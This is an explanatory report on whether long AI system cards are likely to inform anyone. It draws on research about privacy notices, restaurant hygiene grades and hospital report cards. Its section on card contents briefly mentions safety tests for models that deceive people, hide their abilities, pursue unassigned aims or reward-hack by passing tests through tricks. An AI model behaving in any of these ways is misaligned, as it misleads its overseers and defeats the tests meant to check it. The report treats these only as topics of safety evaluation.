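# What research on mandated disclosure teaches about long AI system cards

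## What is a system card, and what is mandated disclosure?

A system card is a document in which the developer of an AI model reports what the model can do, how the developer tested it for safety, what safeguards apply to it and why the developer decided to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies publish one with most of their major models, and some now run past 200 pages. Companies in other industries have published long documents about their products for decades, such as privacy notices, securities prospectuses and drug labels, usually because a law required it. Lawyers, economists and medical researchers have studied who reads those documents and whether anything changes as a result. Their findings offer a way to judge what a long system card is likely to achieve.

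### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of the model card, a shorter document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a 2019 paper. A model card briefly summarizes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) traces the idea to the labels on food and electronics. Google still uses the name and keeps to something like the original idea. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model, and in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) the company promises "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance.

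The word "system" covers more than the model. People usually use a model through a product that adds filters, instructions and access rules, and the product's safety depends on all of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that have identical weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model behaves) but different safeguards, so a description of the weights alone could not distinguish them. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for customers it has vetted.

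Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company publishes a card with each release to discuss the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to deploy it. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule. These cover all of its models at once, and each card records how the new model changes the latest report. Even a very long card is therefore only part of what Anthropic publishes about risk.

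### What fills a long card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, is 147 pages long. Nine pages cover how the model responds to harmful requests, five cover its honesty, and seven cover its behaviour as an agent, when it carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Another fourteen cover tests of its skill at cyberattack and defence, and four cover reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by some trick without doing the real task.

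The next section is the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic's researchers look for signs that the model deceives people, hides its abilities or pursues aims that nobody gave it. It fills 65 pages, or 44% of the card. Of these, 26 pages cover white-box methods, in which researchers inspect the model's internal workings as well as its answers. That part alone is longer than any of the card's other sections. The next nine pages cover model welfare, or whether the model might have interests that matter morally. The card ends with 25 pages of tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks.

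A year later, the proportions had changed. The table compares the Sonnet 4.5 card with the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, whose contents list ends on page 210.

| Section | Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), pages | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), pages |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 9 | 13 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy tests | 25 | 31 |
| Cyber | 14 | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 9 | 18 |
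| Agentic safety | 7 | 13 |
| Honesty | 5 | within alignment |
| Reward hacking | 4 | within alignment |
| Alignment assessment | 65 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 9 | 27 |
| General capabilities | no section | 40 |
| Appendix | none | at least 5 |

The alignment assessment shrank, although it had absorbed the material on honesty and reward hacking. The model welfare section tripled in length, and the newer card added a 40-page section of capability results. A reader who cares only about catastrophic misuse could start with the 45 pages on scaling-policy tests and cyber, but would have to know that before opening the document. Someone choosing a model for office work would want the capability results instead.

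### How long the cards are

System cards vary widely in length between developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the leading developers' cards in mid-2025. Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models had 122 pages. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had 31.5, Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17, and Meta's for Llama 4 had 14.5 when printed from a web browser. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3.

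The gap was even wider on the most serious risks. Anthropic gave them 36 pages, OpenAI 16, Google eight and Meta one. But Anthropic's card, though almost four times as long as OpenAI's, had two pages on tests by outside organizations, while OpenAI's had five.

Anthropic's cards then kept growing for some months. The blogger ypyl (2026), in *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, put the February 2026 card at 212 pages. Another blogger, kingjinsight, counted 232 in the April card for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* gives 244 for the May card. The longest so far seems to be the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 319 pages according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, whose author reads each new card for an audience and admitted to skipping parts of this one. The growth stopped in July, with an Opus 5 card whose contents list ends on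 page 193.

Pages are a rough measure of length, since a page may hold one chart or 500 words. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted words instead in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, an article for the newsletter Free Systems. The 22 model and system cards they collected contain about 476,000 words, an average of about 21,600 each. The system cards alone average about 30,700. Anthropic's are the longest on average and evidently raise that figure, since even OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, is below it at about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of the documents.

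Some of the short cards are short because part of their content is in other documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information on data processing, hardware and software. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, relies on two earlier cards for most of its account of safety measures, so a careful reader may need all three. Anthropic's 122-page Claude 4 card was also accompanied by a separate 25-page report on safeguards. Cards can also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page with a change log, and OpenAI revised the card's alignment section six days after publication. A page count therefore measures only one version of one document.

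Not every reader wants less disclosure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes book-length reviews of system cards, wrote in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's card seemed "stingy" after Anthropic's.

### How long they take to read

The average system card is 30,700 words long, which takes 123 minutes to read at 250 words a minute without a break. That speed is an assumption, and probably too fast for text full of tables, charts and technical terms.

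AI developers published five of these documents in September 2026, not counting a Google card for audio models. Anthropic published the joint card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Google its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, and OpenAI the GPT-6 Astra card on the 3rd. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on the 22nd. The Free Systems index also lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 for that month.

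If each of the five cards had the average length of all 22 documents in the Free Systems collection, they would total 108,000 words and take 7 hours and 12 minutes to read. At the average length of a system card, they would total 153,500 words and take 10 hours and 14 minutes. Two of the five are Anthropic's, so the higher figure is the safer guess, though Google's card is likely to be much shorter than average. Both estimates cover a single reading, without taking notes or looking up what the previous card reported on the same test.

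Ten hours a month is manageable for someone whose job is to follow AI models, but far too much for a person choosing a chatbot to help with a letter. The pace of releases has not slowed since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November.

### Mandated disclosure

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give another party information that helps them make a better decision. The firm that publishes the information, called the discloser, normally knows far more about its product than its customers do. A disclosure law is meant to narrow that gap while leaving the choice to the customer. Lawmakers like this method partly because it looks cheaper and less intrusive than a ban or a price control.

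Researchers have long studied three kinds of disclosure. A privacy notice describes what personal data a company collects and what the company does with it. A prospectus, which a company generally has to issue before it sells shares or bonds to the public, describes the company's business, its finances and the risks to investors. A drug label here means the prescribing information that a manufacturer supplies with a medicine, which covers its approved uses, doses, side effects and warnings.

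The people a disclosure is supposed to protect often rely on an intermediary, such as an analyst, doctor, journalist or researcher, who reads it and acts or advises on their behalf. Patients mostly leave the prescribing information to their doctors, and small investors may depend on an analyst who has read the prospectus. Mowshowitz is an intermediary for system cards, as are Campsie and colleagues, who condensed the cards in their collection to the size of a trading card.

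Developers first published system cards by choice and decided for themselves what to include. Legislators have since made part of this disclosure mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all of this in a system card. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, and the code's safety chapter commits them to reporting on their models to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that it complies with both the Californian act and the European code.

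The law requires only a small part of a long system card, however. California's act does not call for 27 pages on model welfare or 40 pages of capability results. Developers choose to include most of the material, whereas lawyers add pages to a prospectus to satisfy a regulator or avoid a lawsuit.

Research on mandated disclosure is a somewhat weaker guide to system cards where it concerns the motives of disclosers. A firm that is forced to disclose may do only the minimum, while a firm that volunteers 200 pages is plainly doing more. Unlike a company selling shares, a voluntary discloser can also drop a topic from its next card or stop publishing.

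Much of the research, though, is about readers. If people give up on a privacy notice because it is long, hard to read and about things they can do little to change, those reasons apply whether a statute or a communications team produced the text. The disclosers are also in a similar position, since in both cases a firm is reporting on a product it wants to sell. As more of the card becomes legally required, with penalties for false statements, AI developers will face the pressures that already shape prospectuses.

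The questions researchers have asked about older disclosure documents also apply to system cards. Is there a competent reader with a decision to make? Can that reader act on what the document contains, compare it with others, and rely on someone outside the firm to check it? Does any of this lead the discloser to change its conduct? The chain of events from reading to changed conduct is known as the action cycle.

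## Does mandated disclosure ever work?

Researchers disagree about how often disclosure changes what people do. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that it regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the method. Fung, Graham and Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and concluded that some were costly failures while others clearly worked. The evidence partly supports both views, but it favours the sceptics more than it did in 2007, because the most celebrated success, the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, has since lost some of its supporting evidence.

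### The case against disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred statutes that require disclosure. They then reviewed other researchers' studies of whether such laws work, in fields from consumer loans to surgery, and concluded that most do not.

Brevity alone does not seem to make a disclosure work. One of their examples is the very short warning that American police must give suspects in custody about the right to silence and the right to a lawyer. In a study they cite, only 38.5% of detainees showed a good understanding of even the easiest wording, and between 78% and 96% of suspects give up their rights.

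Critics of mandated disclosure concede that nutrition labels have done relatively well. For instance, sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labels became mandatory. But tastes may already have been changing, and people who cut down on one fatty food tended to eat more of another.

In their view, failure is inherent in mandated disclosure because the legislator, the discloser and the reader must all succeed. The legislator must find a real problem, judge correctly that disclosure suits it, choose the right information and write a clear rule. The discloser must then interpret the rule and assemble the facts, and the reader must obtain, understand and use them. Any one of these steps may go well, but it is rare for all of them to.

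The reader's part is hard for two reasons. The overload problem is that one disclosure may hold more than its reader can absorb. The accumulation problem is that a reader may face so many disclosures that even good ones go unread. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book he wrote with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) illustrates both with a mortgage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, designed a simpler mortgage form that did well in its tests. But that form is one of at least 50 that a borrower receives when signing for a loan. The stack can easily exceed 100 pages, and no single agency has the authority to shorten it.

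Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture. Every legislator who adds a disclosure uses up a little of the attention that other disclosures need, and none of them considers that effect. System cards have the same problem. Halving one of the five cards that developers published in September 2026 would save its reader about an hour, but the other four would be as long as before.

### Why legislators keep choosing it

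Mandated disclosure is popular with lawmakers despite how often it seems to fail. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state their interest rates and fees. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give several reasons for such easy majorities besides disclosure's low apparent cost. The burden seems to fall on whoever was hiding something. Disclosure appeals both to people who favour free markets and to people who value personal choice. The firms seldom resist much because they would rather publish information than obey stricter rules.

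Pressure for a new mandate often begins with what the two authors call a "trouble story", such as a family that lost its house after signing a loan it did not understand. The family attracts sympathy and news coverage. Nobody campaigns as hard to remove a disclosure that has become useless, so the pressure is to add more.

Mandates also tend to grow, so a document can become very long without anyone wanting it to. A legislator can always imagine a reader who would benefit from one more fact, and asking for too much seems safer than asking for too little. When a disclosure fails, its supporters can say it needed better content. American lenders already had to make a long list of disclosures before the subprime mortgage crisis, and reformers responded by proposing more.

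### Do intermediaries need disclosure?

Ben-Shahar rejects the defence that experts read long documents on everyone else's behalf. He argues that intermediaries are mostly a substitute for mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work. If he is right, a document for analysts is as wasteful as one for the public.

Restaurant reviews suggest that he is only partly right. He and Schneider count the review website Yelp among their helpful intermediaries, according to an essay in The Regulatory Review. Yelp's reviewers can describe the food and the service, but they cannot inspect the kitchen. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with Yelp and the City of San Francisco to post official hygiene scores on the site. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others. When the site added a warning message for the worst restaurants, purchase intentions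 fell by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

Yelp, the intermediary, had the readers but depended on the city for the facts. Ho makes a related point in *Fudging the nudge* that researchers can check how well a food-safety programme works if the authorities release detailed inspection data. Ben-Shahar's claim holds best where an intermediary can gather the facts itself, for example by buying a product and trying it. The claim is much weaker for facts that only the firm or an inspector can see.

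### What the critics reply

In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book for the *Michigan Law Review*, Bubb accepts much of their diagnosis. He agrees that a sheet of facts meant to aid slow, deliberate decisions rarely helps, because people often do not decide that way. But some disclosures are meant more to influence people than to instruct them, and work through quick, intuitive judgement. Bubb objects to such disclosures on other grounds, but he thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main argument does not apply to them.

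Bubb also rejects their conclusion. They want legislators to abandon mandated disclosure, or at least to presume against it, whereas he wants rigorous tests to establish which disclosures work. His position is more reasonable. Many past failures are a good reason to expect little from the next mandate, but they don't prove that a particular design will fail.

The essay in The Regulatory Review agrees that disclosure has failed, but calls it "a fig leaf for not regulating". It argues that people who must choose among 30 insurance plans for prescription drugs would dislike having to choose even if there were no leaflets. A firm that makes thousands of sales can spread the cost of drafting complicated terms across them, while no customer has time to study the terms of every purchase. On this view, the law should forbid the worst terms and stop firms from using a disclosure as a defence.

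Both sides of this argument expect customers to ignore the document, and neither would be satisfied with a better-written one. They disagree about what should follow. Ben-Shahar sees little loss in dropping a mandate that does not work and would first ask whether the problem needs regulation at all. The essay argues that regulation is usually needed.

### The action cycle

Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly ask whether readers make better decisions. Fung and colleagues care about that too, but they ultimately judge a policy by whether the discloser's conduct improves. They studied 15 American and three international policies of targeted transparency, their term for required disclosure in a standard format that is meant to reduce a specific risk or improve a specific service. Eight of the American policies had enough evaluations to compare more closely. These covered company accounts, restaurant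 hygiene, mortgage lending, nutrition, toxic pollution, workplace chemicals, heart surgery and factory closures.

Their action cycle describes how such a policy is supposed to work:

1. The law makes a discloser publish certain facts about its product or practices.
2. People notice the facts, understand them and revise their view of the product.
3. They act differently, for instance by buying something else or by complaining.
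4. The discloser notices the change and works out the reason for it.
5. The discloser improves the product or practice, and its next disclosure reports the result.

A policy can fail at any of these points. Fung and colleagues give the example of nutrition labels on cookies. If shoppers ignore the label, the policy has no effect. If they switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, or eat more cookies because each one seems healthier, the policy changes what they eat but does not reduce heart disease. Fung and colleagues call a policy effective only if it moves behavior in the direction legislators wanted.

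The second and third steps depend on people's habits. Most people spend limited time on a decision and rely on rules of thumb, so new information has to fit the way they already choose. Fung and colleagues identify three requirements. First, the information must be valuable to the reader. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, because diners have no choice to make. Second, it must fit the reader's routine. Car buyers see a fuel-economy sticker in the showroom, but a home buyer is unlikely to search technical reports for the pollution levels in each neighbourhood. Third, the reader must be able to understand it. Los Angeles makes its restaurant inspections easy to understand by reducing about a hundred criteria to one letter grade.

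The information must also become part of the discloser's routine. A pollution tax gives a factory manager a price for each tonne, and a technical standard specifies what equipment to install. A disclosure law does neither, so the manager has to use sales, complaints or the share price to infer what the public wants. In *Transparency Policies*, a policy brief based on the same research, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) warn that companies may be unable to distinguish this signal from ordinary fluctuations. Even a company that understands the signal may be slow to respond. Carmakers often commit to a design for two or three years, and a small business may lack the money to cut its pollution.

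In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2005) say that success depends most on whether readers use the information and whether the discloser can detect and act on their response. If either condition is missing, the discloser's conduct stays the same. Fung and colleagues also found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. The ones that improved had support from organized groups of users, benefited at least some disclosers, and had content that people could understand.

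### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings. The county's supervisors voted for grade cards a month later, and from 16 January 1998 every restaurant received one after its next inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. For lower scores, the card showed the number instead of a letter. Some cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card, while others at first let owners decide.

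Because the change was sudden, economists could compare restaurants before and after it. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) used the county's inspection results from 1996 to 1998, tax records of the revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999. Where display was compulsory, the grades raised inspection scores by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Customers responded too. Before the grades, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose by only 0.7% at restaurants with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

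The higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner. After grading began, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A, so they relied heavily on the hospital figures to show that hygiene had improved.

Those figures did not hold up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, began re-examining them while planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They had hoped to measure the grades' effect by hospital admissions, but admissions varied too much to detect even a 20% effect. To learn why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and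 collected reports of salmonella infections back to 1964.

A few years before restaurant grades were introduced, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases were already falling when grading began, and they fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

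| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles grades begin) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that largely escaped the outbreak, so the end of the outbreak looked like a benefit of the grades. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation for the other southern counties, as if they too had introduced grades in 1998, and found a drop of about the same size. When they corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

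In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion. They confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested this might be because the Los Angeles rules also improved restaurants in nearby counties. That could be true, but it would not explain why cases began to fall before 1998.

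The re-analysis does not rule out an effect of the grades on health. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader cautioned that even better research designs could miss a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They also did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. In terms of the action cycle, customers responded to the grades and restaurants had a financial reason to care about them, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill.

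This weakens the wider case for disclosure, because Fung and colleagues present the Los Angeles grades as a model of good design. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grading since 2003. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the illness figures in 61% of the debates they identified. Experience elsewhere has been mixed. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group founded by Fung, Graham and Weil, reports that Daniel Ho also found inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

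### Drinking water and hospitals

Mandated disclosure may work even when customers, unlike restaurant diners, cannot easily go elsewhere. Most households cannot change their water supplier, but *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead's 2008 study of tap water reports as evidence that water agencies acted pre-emptively when they had to disclose contaminants. It also describes how some chemical companies reduced their toxic pollution before the public or the press had reacted to the figures.

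In these cases the discloser seems to have skipped the middle of the action cycle, changing its behavior without waiting for readers to respond. A manager who must publish an embarrassing number next year has a reason to improve it now, even if hardly anyone will read it. The quality of the document may matter less for prompting such improvements than for informing customers. In their policy brief, Fung and colleagues criticize the drinking-water reports for using confusing measures that can't be compared, yet suppliers apparently responded to having to publish them. This is encouraging for a document with few readers, but only as long as the discloser believes that somebody who matters might read it.

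A strong response to disclosure can do harm, as with hospital report cards. New York in 1990 and Pennsylvania in 1992 adopted rules for publishing death rates from heart surgery, to help patients choose well and push hospitals to improve. Some studies of clinical records reported large gains. Ben-Shahar and Schneider distrust these findings because a death rate can also fall when hospitals treat healthier patients.

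According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's summary, a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards made doctors and hospitals reluctant to treat severely ill patients. Healthier patients went to the better-rated hospitals and sicker ones to the worse-rated. Costs rose and results got worse, especially for the sickest. The disclosure did change how hospitals behaved, but a surgeon can lower a death rate by turning away dangerous cases as well as by operating better.

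A study cited by Ben-Shahar and Schneider found that nursing homes similarly moved effort from the aspects of care they did not have to report to those they did, with no sign that care improved overall. Weil and colleagues, who are much more favourable to disclosure, accept that when hospitals must publish only some aspects of safety, the unpublished risks may grow.

### Five conditions for a disclosure that works

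The disclosures that worked, wholly or in part, shared several features, which this report sorts into its own five conditions. Fung and colleagues cover similar ideas in six preconditions and ten design principles.

1. A competent reader has a decision to make. Diners read the grade while choosing where to eat, and a letter is easy to understand. American employers must give workers data sheets about dangerous chemicals, but in one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers grasped only about 60% of the contents.

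2. That reader can do something in response. A diner can walk to the next restaurant. A worker who does understand the chemical data sheet may still find it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to use something safer. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 had the same weakness, since they told people that the danger had risen without telling them what to do. The response need not be a purchase. Community groups, for example, have used figures on mortgage lending to press banks to change their practices.

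3. The documents are comparable. Every restaurant in Los Angeles received its grade on the same scale, so a diner could rank two of them at a glance. Drinking-water reports lacked this, and the suppliers' response suggests that a disclosure may have some effect on its publisher without it. Customers, though, cannot reward the better performer if they cannot tell which one it is.

4. Somebody outside the firm checks the facts, and false or missing reports bring penalties. County inspectors, and not the restaurants, decided the grades. American factories report their own toxic emissions, and when Fung and colleagues wrote their brief no systematic audit existed, so nobody knew how accurate the figures were. They consider substantial fines essential because firms have many reasons to play down bad news. The cluster of restaurants at exactly 90 points is a reminder that outside checkers can be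 lenient too.

5. The disclosure has an effect on the discloser. An A brought a Los Angeles restaurant more revenue, and some chemical companies cut their emissions before anyone had complained. The effect also has to be the intended one. Hospitals felt the pressure of their report cards as strongly as any restaurant, and some of them responded by avoiding the patients who most needed surgery.

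## What happened when privacy notices grew long?

Privacy notices nearly quadrupled in average length between 2000 and 2021, and hardly any consumers read them. Companies still had reason to word them carefully, because an American regulator treated the notices as promises and took action against firms that broke them.

### What goes into a notice

Privacy notices on American websites, also called privacy policies, began as voluntary documents, as system cards did. McDonald and Cranor (2008) recount in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* that in the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, feared new legislation would stifle the young internet, so it encouraged companies to publish notices voluntarily. A 1998 report for the agency found that 92% of commercial sites collected some kind of data, but only 14% gave a comprehensive account of their practices.

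Later laws specified more of what a notice must contain. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, a notice has to state who is collecting the data, for what purpose and on what legal basis. It must also state who will receive the data, how long the company will keep it and what rights people have, including the right to complain to a regulator. California's Consumer Privacy Act added requirements in 2020, and a company with customers in both places may have to comply with both laws. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of research, reports that complying with several laws has made notices longer and more complex, even though some rules are meant to make them easier to understand.

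### How much notices grew

For *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) collected more than 50,000 different English-language notices dating from 1996 to 2021, many from an archive of old web pages. The average notice grew from 1,146 words in 2000 to 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021.

Notices were already growing before the GDPR, but they grew sharply around the time it took effect. Between March and June 2018, notices that mention the GDPR gained 928 words on average, while the others gained 159. The pattern was similar for California's act. Notices that mention it gained 1,104 words between December 2019 and June 2020, while the others lost 164. The timing suggests that the laws caused much of the extra growth. They may not have caused all of it, because companies that mention these laws may differ from the rest in other ways, such as size.

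Wagner gives two reasons why the notices grew. First, companies had to add text to meet the new requirements, and they may have copied long phrases from the laws to be sure of complying. Copying is safer for a lawyer than paraphrasing, which might leave something out. Second, companies had more to describe. Over the years, the notices mentioned more use of location data, more data that sites gather without the user typing anything, and more sharing with unnamed third parties.

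A similar change followed an earlier American law on health privacy. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) cites a study of 24 notices from nine healthcare websites. The study found that the notices became more descriptive after the law but less clear and harder to read.

The size of the increase depends on the sample. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), which draws on about a million documents, reports that the median length rose about 74%, from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. Wagner suggests that these notices are shorter than those in Wagner's dataset because the collection includes more of the less popular websites, or because Wagner took more care to retrieve complete texts. Both datasets show faster growth after the GDPR.

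The language also got harder. Wagner used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences get longer and words have more syllables. A score above 60 counts as plain English, and a text below 30 suits university graduates. The average notice scored 37 in 2001, 34 in 2011 and 31 in 2021. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45, and only 6.7% of the 2021 notices scored above that. These scores can't show whether anyone understood the notices, but they do show that simpler wording did not make up for the added length.

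Most privacy notices are much shorter than a system card. At 250 words a minute, the average notice in 2021 took 17 minutes to read, compared with about two hours for the average system card. Microsoft's privacy notice, the longest in Wagner's collection, took 152 minutes.

### The cost of reading every notice

It is not unreasonable to ask someone to spend 17 minutes, or ten in 2008, reading a privacy notice once. McDonald and Cranor wanted to know what would happen if people read all of them. The median notice in their sample of 75 popular websites was 2,514 words long, which would take about ten minutes to read at their assumed speed of 250 words a minute.

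They then estimated how many websites an American visits in a year. Audience figures existed only for weeks and months, so they multiplied the monthly figure by 12 and reduced the result to allow for repeat visits.

| Step | At work | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Different websites a month | 59 | 112 |
| Multiplied by 12 months | 708 | 1,344 |
| Reduction for repeat visits | × 0.66 | × 0.74 |
| Different websites a year | 467 | 995 |

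The two totals add up to 1,462 websites. At ten minutes each, reading the notices would take 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its inputs work out to 244.

McDonald and Cranor also estimated the value of that time, counting an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it. At those rates, reading every notice would cost each American internet user $3,534 a year and the country $781 billion. By comparison, all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion in 2007.

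Skimming privacy notices would save less time than one might expect. In an online test with 212 participants, people took about six minutes to find a company's street address near the end of a notice. At that rate, skimming every notice for one such fact would take a person 154 hours a year.

McDonald and Cranor's estimate is best understood as a test of the policy behind privacy notices. The FTC expected consumers to compare websites' practices and choose the ones they liked, which would require even more reading than the estimate assumes. It would not be sensible to read 1,462 notices, and McDonald and Cranor concede that someone worried only about credit-card theft can ignore sites that never ask for a card number.

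Each notice takes only ten minutes to read, but there are 1,462 of them, so the problem is much less what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call overload than what they call accumulation. Even if every company had cut its notice in half, reading them all would still have taken 122 hours.

The time needed to read privacy policies has since increased. Wagner applied the 2021 lengths to the same number of websites and estimated more than 400 hours of reading a year. Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist at the Washington Post, added up the words in the privacy policies for the apps on his phone and got nearly a million, according to an article on Carnegie Mellon University's website. At 250 words a minute, they would take about 67 hours to read.

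### Whether anyone reads them

People overstate how often they read privacy notices. In one American survey, 65% of people over 50 claimed to read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) observed what people do by inviting 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could open its privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" button, and 74% skipped it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read.

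The students could not skip NameDrop's terms of service. Reading them properly would have taken at least 15 minutes, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had hidden two outrageous clauses in the terms. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* quotes the other, which made users "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed the two clauses.

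Students may be unusually careless, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated their experiment with 500 American adults aged 50 or over (*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, 2022). Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% agreed to terms that this time demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ". The older adults spent somewhat longer on the terms than the students, about 81 seconds on average.

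These experiments may exaggerate how little people care. The researchers told the older participants that they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so signing up may have seemed harmless.

Data on real shoppers show even less reading. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, which sets out what a buyer may do with the software and what the seller owes in return. Most of those who opened it read no more than a small part.

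The result concerns licences rather than privacy notices, but it is relevant to a common defence of long documents. Some economists argue that an "informed minority" of careful buyers can protect everyone else, because a seller usually cannot tell who has read the contract and so must offer everyone good terms or lose the careful buyers. In a numerical example from the economic literature, the market works well if a third of buyers are informed, but the real share is only 0.1% to 0.2%.

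In a 2009 draft with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues estimated that adding one favourable term, a promise of maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every customer who read the licence. They thought this would probably remain true even if 10 or 100 times as many people read the licence.

Shoppers showed some care, opening licences more often when the seller was small or the software was free, perhaps because these seemed more suspicious. People seem to focus on firms they do not know and rely on reputation for the rest. That is reasonable for an individual, but it gives large, familiar companies little reason to improve their terms.

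Making licences more prominent made almost no difference to how many people read them, according to Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), which used similar browsing data. The few who did read a licence were just as likely to buy when it strongly favoured the seller.

### How the FTC used the notices

The FTC can act on a privacy notice even if no customer has read it, because it does not have to prove that any particular customer read the promise and relied on it. Since the late 1990s, it has used its power over unfair and deceptive business practices to hold companies to what they publish about privacy. Even a website with no general duty to post a notice could get into trouble for posting a false one.

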